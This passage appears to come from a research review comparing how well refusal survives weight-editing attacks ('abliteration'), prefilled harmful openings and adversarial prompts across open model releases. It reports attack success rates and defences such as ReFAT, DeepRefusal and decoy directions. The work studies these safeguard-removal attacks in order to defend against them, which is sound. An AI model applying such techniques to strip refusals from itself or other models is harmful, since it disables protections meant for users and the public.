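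| Model | Unmodified | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 40.4% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 31.1% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% | 94.2% | 38.9% |

DPO raised abstention by 4.5 points in the larger InternVL model and by 54 points in Qwen. SFT and ORPO gave high abstention rates in all three models, probably because both directly train the model to write the example answer, while DPO only has to make that answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A model can satisfy DPO's objective and still give some third answer most of the time. For the same reason, Nguyen and colleagues' results for ORPO may not hold for DPO.

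A high abstention rate can also hide poor answers. Suresh and colleagues found that up to 33.2% of the smaller InternVL model's responses after ORPO combined refusal language with an attempt to answer, as did up to 24.1% of Qwen's after DPO. Similarly, the Hausa models in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* refused every harmful prompt after DPO, but 94% to 95% of their refusals were of low quality.

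## Comparing model families and releases under one protocol

Controlled training experiments can isolate a cause, but they don't show whether refusal is becoming harder to remove from released models. The developer of one editing method has claimed that deleting a refusal direction works on older models but increasingly fails on the newest ones. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this claim on older and newer releases from four families. ("Abliteration" is a common name for removing refusal by editing a model's weights.) Newer releases were not harder to edit in general, and each family's result depended heavily on the protocol.

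### Five pairs of releases

Young compared four main pairs of models: Qwen3.8-27B with Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-4-31B with Gemma-2-27B, Olmo-3.1-32B with OLMo-2-32B, and Mistral-Small-3.2 with Mistral-Small-2409. A fifth pair is two smaller Qwen models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each pair, the newer model came out 9 to 23 months after the older one.

Young edited each model in the main pairs with three direction-based methods, which delete one or a few estimated refusal directions, and one higher-rank method, which can change the weights along many more directions. Young also used a fourth direction-based method on the small pair. Each method had the same number of attempts on each model and the same limit on how far an edit could shift the model's first-token probabilities on harmless prompts. Young kept the attempt within this limit that had the fewest refusals on a separate set of development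 prompts.

The test set has 972 harmful requests. Of these, 772 come from JailbreakBench, XSTest, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, and 200 are requests for malicious code from a collection that Young helped compile. Each model answered each request once, with its reasoning mode off, and a judge model called WildGuard classified each answer as a refusal or not. Let $R_{m,e}$ be the residual refusal, which is the share of the 972 requests that model $m$ still refuses after edit $e$. The change between releases is $R_{\text{new},e} - R_{\text{old},e}$, which is positive when the edit left more refusal in the newer model. The table averages results over the direction-based methods.

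| Pair | Refusal before editing, older → newer | Residual refusal, older → newer | Change, in points | Change after baseline adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 76.8% → 89.9% | 31% → 42% | +10.7 | −2.4 |
| Gemma | 88.3% → 89.3% | 61% → 66% | +4.7 | +3.7 |
| OLMo | 83.2% → 84.1% | 21% → 58% | +36.9 | +36.0 |
| Mistral Small | 55.7% → 73.6% | 14% → 13% | −1.2 | −19.2 |
| Small Qwen pair | 72.1% → 88.5% | 25% → 42% | +17.3 | +0.9 |

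Young predicted that the newer model would keep more refusal under every method, but none of the four main pairs fits that prediction. The average change over those pairs is +12.8 points, with a 95% interval from −13.9 to +39.5, so the data don't establish a general trend in either direction.

### Adjusting for what the unmodified model refused

The newer Qwen and Mistral models refused more than their predecessors before any editing. A higher residual refusal might therefore reflect a higher starting point rather than more resistance to the edit. The baseline adjustment subtracts the difference between the unmodified models:

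$$(R_{\text{new},e} - R_{\text{old},e}) - (R_{\text{new},0} - R_{\text{old},0})$$

where 0 stands for no edit. For Qwen this turns an increase of 10.7 points into a decrease of 2.4. It hardly changes the OLMo result, because the two unmodified OLMo models refuse at almost the same rate.

Subtracting the initial gap can overcorrect, though. Suppose an older model starts with a refusal rate of 60% and a newer one with 80%, and an edit removes three quarters of the refusals from each. The rates fall to 15% and 20%, leaving the newer model 5 points higher. Subtracting the initial gap of 20 points gives −15, which makes the newer model look much easier to edit, although the edit worked equally well on both.

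Mistral's −19.2 is largely a result of this kind, since both edited models ended up at about the same low level. Young also calculated the share of originally refused requests that each model still refused after the edit, which would be 25% for both models in the example. On this measure, Mistral's change shrinks to −6.6 points, with an interval that includes zero, while OLMo's is +43.4.

### Two estimates of run-to-run variation

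The search for an edit is partly random, so repeating it on the same model can produce a better or worse edit. Young repeated the search only for the small Qwen pair, which gave ten combinations of model and method with two runs each. Residual refusal differed significantly between the two runs in all ten combinations, by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. With the higher-rank method, the newer small model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one in the first run, but no more in the second.

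If $d_i$ is the difference between the two runs of combination $i$, the standard deviation of a single run is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{2n}}$$

which comes to 9.2 points for these ten combinations. Young's first estimate assumes that every model varies by this amount. A change averaged over three methods then has a standard deviation of $9.2\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 7.5 points, and a 95% margin of about 15. The OLMo increase of 36.9 points is well outside that margin, and the small pair's increase is just outside its own. The Qwen, Gemma and Mistral changes are all within it.

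But a constant variation isn't realistic at the extremes, because a model that refuses 1% of requests can't drop by nine points. The second estimate lets the variation depend on the refusal rate $p$:

$$\sigma(p) = 0.83\,p(1-p)$$

This gives about 21 points at a refusal rate of 50% and 4 points at 5%. Most of the edited OLMo models have refusal rates in the middle of the range, so the margin on their change grows to about 27 points. The increase still exceeds this margin, with an interval of roughly 10 to 64 points. The small pair's increase no longer exceeds its margin. Two large changes under the higher-rank method, +34.4 points for Qwen and −26.0 for Gemma, also pass the first test but fail the second.

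OLMo's increase passes both tests because it is so large, not because Young measured it more precisely. Ten pairs of runs on models with 4 and 7 billion parameters are also limited evidence of how much results vary in models with 32 billion. They can't show which of the two estimates is better. At the upper end of the second estimate's uncertainty, even OLMo's increase would be within the margin.

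Neither estimate covers variation from training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) post-trained three base models on the same data, each with four random seeds. In five of the twelve resulting models, no candidate refusal direction passed all the selection checks. These five were all four models from one base and one of the four from another. Because the models from that second base differed only in their seed, the seed alone can decide whether the standard procedure finds an acceptable direction. A released model is usually the result of one training run, so some of the difference between two releases could be due to chance.

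### Different methods and different requests

Averaging across the methods hides large disagreements between them. The table gives the change in residual refusal, in percentage points, from the older to the newer release.

| Method | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | +26.9 | +16.4 | +34.8 | −4.3 |
| Another single-direction method | +10.1 | −4.7 | +61.4 | −2.9 |
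| Several directions | −4.7 | +2.6 | +14.4 | +3.5 |
| Higher-rank method | +34.4 | −26.0 | −2.5 | −0.7 |

Taken alone, the first method's results suggest that the newer Gemma resists removal, while the last method's results suggest the opposite. The first method failed on Gemma-4, which refused 89.3% of requests before the edit and 90.1% after. Excluding this result changes Gemma's direction-based average from +4.7 to −1.1.

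The choice of requests matters just as much for Gemma. Its direction-based change was +49.3 points on the 200 malicious-code requests and −6.8 points on the 772 public ones. The average is +4.7 because there are almost four times as many public requests. If the two sets were weighted equally, the average would be about +21. Part of the rise on code requests was there before any editing, since the unmodified Gemma-4 refused them at a rate 27 points higher than the unmodified Gemma-2 did.

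Google may have strengthened refusal of malicious code specifically, in which case the code result is real but is weak evidence about other topics. The code collection also hasn't been peer-reviewed. The OLMo increase, by contrast, comes mostly from the public requests (+45.2 points, compared with +4.8 on code). Nearly half of the edited models in the main pairs refused none of the code requests, which leaves little room for differences on code.

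Residual refusal also depends on how hard the experimenter tries. Publicly available edited versions of two of the newer models had much lower refusal rates than Young's best versions (1.4% compared with 14.0% for Qwen3.8, and 0.7% compared with 10.8% for Olmo-3.1). They also scored within a point of the unedited models on capability tests. Young's figures are therefore upper bounds on the lowest refusal rate an edit can reach, and the ranking of models might change with stronger edits.

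### Normalisation layers

A model's architecture can make an edit incomplete. In the Gemma and OLMo models that Young tested, a normalisation layer rescales the output of each attention or MLP block before it is added to the residual stream. The rescaling differs between dimensions, so it can bring back part of a direction that the edit removed.

In the earlier two-number example, the refusal direction was $(0.6, 0.8)$ and removal left the activation $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along that direction. If a normalisation layer then doubles the first number, the result is $(1.6, -0.6)$. Its dot product with the refusal direction is $0.96 - 0.48 = 0.48$, so some of the refusal signal is present again.

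Young corrected one of the single-direction methods for this effect, but not the other two. The correction lowered residual refusal by 19.9 points in Gemma-4 but by only 4.2 in Gemma-2, which changed the Gemma comparison from −4.7 to −20.4 points. It had less effect on the OLMo comparison, reducing the increase from 61.4 to 57.0 points. Normalisation therefore explains little of the OLMo result under the corrected method.

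The corrected edit also lowered Gemma-4's average score on five capability tests by 21.4 points, with a 53-point drop on one coding test, so some of the lost refusal may come from general damage to the model. The edit stayed within the limit on first-token changes, which shows that meeting this limit doesn't ensure that a model keeps its abilities. A comparison therefore needs to test those abilities directly.

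### Judge agreement after ablation

Editing changes how models answer as well as whether they refuse, which makes refusals harder to count. Young compared WildGuard's labels with those of a keyword list and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on the unmodified models and 0.40 on the edited models in the main pairs. Kappa can fall because refusals become rarer, but the share of answers on which the two methods agreed also fell, from about 92% to 72%. WildGuard and a second judge model still agreed at 0.82 after ablation.

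Disclaimers account for much of the disagreement. An edited model may answer a request and add that the activity is illegal, which a keyword list can count as a refusal. The list counted 39.9% of full answers from all 42 edited models as refusals, while WildGuard counted 31.5%. When Young applied the list only to the first 100 tokens, the overall gap almost disappeared, but the two still differed by an average of seven points per model, with the list higher for some models and lower for others. Young's search used a keyword count to choose between edits, so it may have chosen better edits for some models than for others.

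Nobody has checked WildGuard against human labels on edited models, so its closer agreement with another judge model doesn't prove that it is right. On SORRY-Bench, it missed about a quarter of refusals. WildGuard and OLMo also share a developer, which used some of WildGuard's training prompts in OLMo's post-training. The OLMo result doesn't seem to depend on this connection, since the increase under the second judge was 32.3 points.

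Counting harmful answers instead of refusals also changes the verdict on the Qwen pair. The HarmBench classifier judged about 75% of the edited models' non-refusals in the main pairs to be harmful. The newer Qwen gave fewer harmful answers than the older one after all four methods, and by this measure the pair would have met Young's original prediction.

### Does the OLMo result show distributed refusal?

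Olmo-3.1 still refused 42% to 68% of requests after the direction-based methods, but only 10.8% after the higher-rank one. An edit's rank is the number of independent directions along which it changes a weight matrix. If the newer model spreads refusal over many directions, removing a few would leave most of it, and a higher-rank edit could remove more. Consistent with this explanation, the method that removes several directions left less refusal in Olmo-3.1 than either single-direction method, while in OLMo-2 one of the single-direction methods worked best.

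However, the methods differ in more than rank. The direction-based ones estimate a refusal direction and then delete it, while the higher-rank one optimises the model's outputs without estimating a direction. Poor estimates in Olmo-3.1 would make the direction-based methods fail even if refusal depended on a single direction. A higher rank also doesn't guarantee more removal. In Qwen3.8, the higher-rank method left 40.4% refusal, while one of the single-direction methods left 14.0%.

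Self-repair, which Young didn't measure, is another possibility. When an experimenter disables one component of a language model, later layers sometimes compensate. If Olmo-3.1 does this more than OLMo-2, refusal could return after a direction-based edit even if refusal occupies only a few directions.

Chance may also contribute, since the higher-rank figure for each OLMo model comes from one run. The change between releases was 39.3 points lower under the higher-rank method than under the direction-based methods, with an interval of 9.9 to 68.8. The interval also excludes zero when calculated with the second estimate of run-to-run variation, but not when calculated with the upper end of that estimate's uncertainty range. Young calls the comparison of the two kinds of method preliminary.

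Young mentions more varied refusal openings as a possible cause, based on *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, which raised stable rank in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 by varying the openings. Young didn't measure stable rank in the larger models. The OLMo-2 experiment also suggests another explanation, because removing the direction had its largest effect when the model first reached its maximum refusal rate and less effect as training went on. A release with more refusal training might therefore resist ablation better even if its refusals all began the same way.

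In the preprint on GPT-OSS, removing one direction from OLMo 3 7B eliminated every refusal on the test requests, which suggests that distributed refusal is not a general property of the OLMo 3 family. The 32B model could still have distributed refusal, since it differs in size and version. A more direct test would use one method with one objective, increase only the number of directions it can change, and repeat each search several times. If the remaining refusals fell steadily as directions were added in Olmo-3.1 but dropped at once in OLMo-2, distributed refusal would be a much stronger explanation.

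### Twenty-four models with one method

Young compares these pair-by-pair differences with the results of a larger study, *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026), which applied one method to 24 open models. The models came from nine developers and ranged from 0.6 billion to about a trillion parameters. All three researchers work for Cracken AI, which wanted a model that would help with authorised hacking but keep its other refusals, so they computed the refusal direction from cybersecurity requests. They removed that direction from each model, then used a keyword list to count refusals on 360 harmful prompts from public benchmarks.

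Model size didn't predict the effect. The refusal rate of Kimi K2, the largest model, fell by 22.8 percentage points, while that of Mistral-Large, with 123 billion parameters, didn't fall at all. Qwen3-8B's rate fell by 38.9 points and Qwen3-14B's by only 1.4. Using a different method, Winninger also found the 14B model harder to change than the 8B one, so this gap is less likely to be an artifact of one protocol.

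Hadetskyi and colleagues conclude that the type of safety training and the architecture are the best predictors. Models with DPO-based training lost a median of about 30 points. The researchers report losses of 5 to 8 points for models trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, but Qwen3-8B, which is a GRPO model, falls outside that range in their own figures. The more serious problem is that every GRPO model in the study is a Qwen3 model, and both models with undisclosed training come from Mistral. The apparent effect of the training method could therefore come from anything else those developers do differently. The evidence on architecture is weaker, because the results for the two main types overlap substantially.

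Their Mistral result also conflicts with Young's. In their test, refusal fell by less than one point in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small model, which they class as resistant. Young's direction-based edits cut refusal in Mistral-Small-3.2, a model of the same size, from 73.6% to between 4.0% and 28.5%. The protocol is a more likely cause than the difference between the two versions. Hadetskyi and colleagues matched their harmful and harmless requests by topic, and in Petrov's small study such matching almost eliminated the effect of removal. Hadetskyi and colleagues also acknowledge that other techniques can remove refusal from Mistral-Large.

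The source of the requests affected the size of the result, as it did with Gemma in Young's study. After Hadetskyi and colleagues edited Kimi K2, its refusal rate on cybersecurity requests fell from 100% to 7% on their own test set, but only from 88% to 51% on the public benchmarks. They found that the edited model complied most readily with requests similar to those used to compute the direction.

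A cleaner test varies the training within one model. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) did this with six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed in their pretraining data. According to Young, the version with the full set of safety measures kept its refusals best. But the test used only 50 harmful prompts, and people labelled ten prompts to check the judges, so it can detect only large differences.

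### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

At a minimum, two models need to face the same conditions in these respects:

- The requests, the system prompt, the reasoning setting and the maximum answer length, with each model using its own chat template.
- The prompts and procedure for finding a direction, the number of attempts, and the rule for choosing between them.
- The limit on side effects, together with tests of the edited models' abilities.
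- The judge, and the part of the answer that it reads.

The models should also be close in size. In Young's small pair, the newer model is smaller, so the results can't separate the effect of a newer release from the effect of size. Each edited model needs to be compared with its own unmodified version, and reports should include both the raw change and the share of original refusals that remain alongside any subtraction.

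Comparing models under one protocol isn't enough if another reasonable protocol would change the conclusion. Young therefore recommends at least one direction-based and one higher-rank method, two or more runs of each, requests from more than one source, two judges, and more than one limit on side effects. Young also recommends having people label a sample of the answers on which the judges disagree. With 100 such answers per pair of models, an error rate near 10% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. Young's study had no human labels and repeated the searches only for the small pair of models.

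## Whether the measures track the same property

Two models compared fairly on one measure may not rank the same way on another. The rankings might agree if few refusal directions, shallow token depth and weak benchmark results all had the same underlying cause. In that case, a developer could fix one weakness and expect the others to improve, and an auditor could run whichever test is easiest. The best way to check for a shared cause is to train a model to resist one weakness and then measure the others. The few experiments that do this mostly provide evidence against a shared cause.

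### Why a single fragility is plausible

Repetitive refusals in the training data could cause both shallow token depth and refusal activity in few directions. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* suggests the second effect.

Attacks that only change the prompt may get past refusal in much the same way as directional ablation does. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found that four kinds of adversarial prompt pushed activations away from the refusal direction in three chat models. When they reset the component along that direction to its average for harmful requests without an attack, the attacks largely stopped working. If adversarial prompts and ablation do work similarly, a model that resists one should resist the other.

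Training against one weakness can leave another in place without refuting the hypothesis, because one test may be harder to pass. Suppose each model has a single level of robustness, and it withstands ablation above level 3 and preset openings above level 5. Training that raises a model from 2 to 4 fixes only the weakness to ablation. But no level lets a model withstand preset openings and fail under ablation. So if one kind of training fixes only the weakness to ablation, and another fixes only the weakness to preset openings, a single level can't explain both results.

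### Training against ablation

ReFAT, a defence by Yu and colleagues, fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from its activations for part of that training. It recomputes the direction every few steps because the direction shifts as the model learns. They measured attack success on 400 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, averaged over three judge models, and over-refusal on 100 XSTest prompts. Each cell in the table gives the figures for the unmodified model, the model after ordinary refusal training on the same data, and the model after ReFAT, in that order.

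| Model | Plain requests | Adversarial suffix | Direction removed | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 10.4% → 4.9% → 7.6% | 27.1% → 28.3% → 13.3% | 53.3% → 50.8% → 10.4% | 97.2% → 96.4% → 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.1% → 13.5% → 5.8% | 63.5% → 57.5% → 16.6% | 85.6% → 70.0% → 21.1% | 92.4% → 88.4% → 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 28.7% → 5.1% → 5.2% | 61.4% → 54.7% → 11.6% | 92.8% → 44.2% → 18.8% | 89.2% → 88.4% → 88.7% |

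ReFAT improved several measures at once. Its training included no adversarial suffixes, but it at least halved their success rate in all three models, as the hypothesis predicts. Over-refusal hardly changed, though the training data included 150 other XSTest examples, which probably helped limit it.

On plain requests, ordinary refusal training did about as well as ReFAT in Llama-3 and Gemma, so a benchmark of such requests would have rated the two versions of each model as roughly equal. Yet ordinary training left attack success under ablation at 50.8% in Llama-3 and 44.2% in Gemma. Yu and colleagues did not test preset openings, so their results provide no evidence about token depth.

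### Opposite results in the same model

Very few studies report ablation, preset openings and plain requests for the same models. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported all three for versions of Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, and for some versions of Mistral 7B. Their defence, DeepRefusal, removes the refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during fine-tuning, and also trains the model to refuse after a harmful opening. They also trained versions of Llama-3 8B with only one of these components.

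The table gives attack success on up to 500 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, and over-refusal on 200 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. The fourth row shows latent adversarial training, an older defence that perturbs a model's activations to provoke harmful answers and trains the model to resist.

| Version of Llama-3 8B | Plain requests | Direction removed | Preset opening | Over-refusal |
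|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.4% | 92.5% | 86.8% | Not reported |
| Ordinary refusal training | 0.2% | 83.5% | 82.7% | 39.5% |
| Trained on preset openings only | 0.6% | 77.7% | 3.0% | 20.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 91.0% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| Trained under ablation only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.7% | Not reported |
| DeepRefusal (both) | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 29.0% |

Training on preset openings fixed the weakness to preset openings but left most of the weakness to ablation. Training under ablation did the reverse. The gaps are far larger than sampling error, and no single level of robustness could produce both rows. Every version gave harmful answers to fewer than 3% of plain requests, so that column does not predict the others.

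Part of this contrast is in dispute. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports attack success of only 2.0% after removing the difference in means from a Llama-3 8B model also trained on preset openings, compared with 77.7% in the table. If the 2.0% figure is right, training for token depth can also protect against ablation.

The evidence from latent adversarial training is more consistent. Xie, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.0% attack success under ablation, Coalson and Hong 51.5%, and Yu and colleagues 45.0%, probably all on the same released model. The figures differ widely, but in each case ablation remains a serious weakness in a model that withstood preset openings completely. Some of the spread comes from the protocol, since even for the unmodified Llama-3 8B, Yu and colleagues report 53.3% and the other two papers about 92%. Yu and colleagues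 average the scores of three judges, and they set the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero.

Models without these defences show a similar mismatch. Ablation defeated refusal at similar rates in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B (92.5%, 90.4% and 78.9%), but preset openings succeeded 86.8%, 30.1% and 17.5% of the time. By contrast, GPT-OSS in separate studies mostly kept refusing after the removal of one direction, but not after a short preset opening.

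A model can also pass both tests and fail a third. After DeepRefusal training, Mistral 7B gave almost no harmful answers under ablation or preset openings, but it still gave harmful answers to 73.5% of requests that an attack had rewritten as code, down from 86.5%. Young cites work on defences against harmful fine-tuning that did little to stop ablation. Attack success on Llama-3.1 8B, counting the best of 96 edits, was 79% to 98% with those defences and 99% without them.

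This doesn't rule out a common cause in ordinary post-training, such as repetitive refusals, though two problems with the same cause can still need separate fixes. But it does mean that an auditor can't substitute one measure for another.

### Several independent directions

Coalson and Hong's own defence deliberately increases the number of refusal directions. In each of ten rounds, it finds a new direction, removes it along with any found earlier, and trains the model to refuse without them.

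They tested five models on 200 harmful requests (100 for one of the attacks on Qwen). The table gives attack success before and after training. One column averages it over six kinds of adversarial prompt, and the next averages it over two ways of estimating the direction. The preset openings were 5 to 25 tokens long.

| Model | Adversarial prompts | Direction removed | Preset opening, after training | Safe XSTest prompts answered |
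|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 65.0% → 0.8% | About 5–25% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama-3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 92.5% → 8.5% | 83.5–87.5% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 92.0% → 0.8% | At most 5.5% | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 52.0% → 0.0% | At most 5.5% | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | Not reported | At most 5.5% | 94% → 96% |

Average attack success with preset openings across all five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. The range for Llama-2 follows from that average and the other models' figures.

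The defence protected the Gemma and Qwen models against preset openings, although its training included none. This is the best evidence for a shared property. The defence didn't work in Llama-3 8B, where the result was close to the 83.7% that Xie, Zhang and colleagues found for the same starting model after a different kind of ablation training. Resistance therefore seems to carry over in some models but not others, and nobody has explained why.

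The evidence that the extra directions matter is also most detailed for Llama-3 8B. Removing all ten directions found during training raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. When Coalson and Hong trained a version that blocked only the newest direction in each round, removing its ten directions raised attack success to 97%. The last five directions were almost inactive on harmful requests, so the ten directions are not ten separate mechanisms. But three of them, each added alone, could make the model refuse more than 90% of benign requests. Llama-3 8B therefore had several ways to produce a refusal, and a preset opening still bypassed all of them.

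More directions did help against adversarial prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, attacks succeeded about five times as often against the version that blocked only the newest direction as against the full method. Both versions answered about the same number of harmless requests, so the difference is unlikely to come from a general increase in refusals.

### Gains that come with over-refusal

A general shift towards refusing may explain the disputed result for preset-opening training. In Coalson and Hong's tests, this training reduced the success rate of attacks that remove the difference in means to between 1.0% and 2.0% in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. These models also answered only 26% to 40% of safe XSTest prompts after the training, down from 72% to 98%. Gemma 2 9B still answered all the safe prompts, and the attack's success rate on it fell from 60.0% to 42.5%.

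A lower threshold for refusing would explain this pattern. Suppose a model refuses when its total harm signal exceeds 5, and a harmful request produces a signal of 9. Ablation removes 6, leaving too little for a refusal. If training lowers the threshold to 2, the remaining 3 is enough and the model refuses despite the ablation, even though refusal is no more distributed than before. The model also now refuses a safe prompt that sounds alarming and produces a signal of 3. The three models still answered about 97% of everyday requests from Alpaca, which would have signals near zero, so testing only ordinary instructions would not have revealed the change.

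Over-refusal doesn't fully explain resistance to ablation. In experiments by Xie, Zhang and colleagues, ordinary refusal training produced 39.5% over-refusal and almost no protection. They also varied how often DeepRefusal removed the refusal direction during training.

| Probability of removal in training | Attack success, rewritten as code | Attack success, direction removed | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
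| 0 | 46.7% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Nearly all the protection against ablation appeared as removal increased from 0.3 to 0.5, while over-refusal rose by only five points. Further removal mostly added over-refusal. Requests rewritten as code had already stopped working at 0.3, when ablation still succeeded on 73.5% of requests. A model can therefore resist disguised prompts at a much lower level of removal than it needs to resist ablation, even though both attacks may act on the same direction.

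Over-refusal can also improve a benchmark score. On SORRY-Bench requests in five languages, DeepRefusal cut Llama-3 8B's attack success from 20–29% to 0.2–0.7%, or at most three of the 440 requests in each language. If the paper's score counts fulfilment the way SORRY-Bench does, the model therefore declined at least 47 of the 50 advice requests in every language, which many developers would consider a fault.

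The defences may make models refuse harmless prompts more often than their own tests suggest. Xie, Zhang and colleagues trained models on 500 examples from XSTest and OR-Bench, and Coalson and Hong used 200 prompts from XSTest. Both studies tested on separate prompts, but these were very similar to the training prompts. Coalson and Hong's XSTest results also rest on only 50 prompts, so a change of a few points could be due to chance.

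### Longer refusals

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the form of the refusals in the training data to try to protect models against ablation. They fine-tuned three chat models on 4,289 harmful prompts, each answered with a neutral overview of the topic, then a refusal, then the reason for it, and on 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They tested the protection with 550 harmful questions.

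| Model | Original: refusal before → after ablation | Longer refusals: before → after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

The improvement is large, but the scores may overstate how often the models still refused. The judge classified answers as safe or unsafe, so a model that wrote the harmless overview and never reached the refusal would count as refusing. A second safety classifier gave similar results (89.3% to 94.6%), but it would also count such answers as refusals. Ablation also did more damage to two of the retrained models than to the originals. For example, the retrained Llama-2's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.6 points after ablation, while the original's fell by 0.7.

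The study didn't test over-refusal or preset openings. A test with preset openings would have been useful because these models had learned to refuse after a stretch of ordinary text. If the measures track a single fragility, the models should also recover better from a preset opening. A StrongREJECT score wouldn't be a fair third measure for them, since the training data included its requests.

### Resisting ablation without more directions

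Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the protection to a refusal signal spread over more directions, but they didn't count directions. Their evidence is how much ablation reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and benign prompts. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the distance fell by 38% in the original model and 13% in the retrained one. This means more of the difference lay outside the removed direction after retraining, but some of it could reflect the prompts' subject matter rather than refusal.

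Other work suggests that robustness doesn't require more directions. Young describes a study in which adversarial safety fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model moved its refusal representation to an earlier layer and left it low-dimensional. Young doesn't say how much more robust the model became, and the result comes from only one model. But if the training worked as intended, it made refusal harder to defeat without adding dimensions. An auditor who relied on stable rank or a similar count would then have missed the improvement.

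A model can become more resistant to ablation even when refusal itself stays the same. Another defence that Young cites adds decoy directions, which make the experimenter's estimate of the refusal direction less accurate. It cut the success rate of an ablation attack on Llama-3 8B from 88.7% to 18%, but the model's refusals could still depend on a single direction that the experimenter no longer finds.

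In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) also hides the refusal direction, by editing the model's weights. After ablation, the protected Gemma 2 9B scored 14.7 points higher on refusal than the unprotected model, but the two produced harmful outputs at about the same rate. The extra refusals must mostly have replaced answers that weren't harmful.
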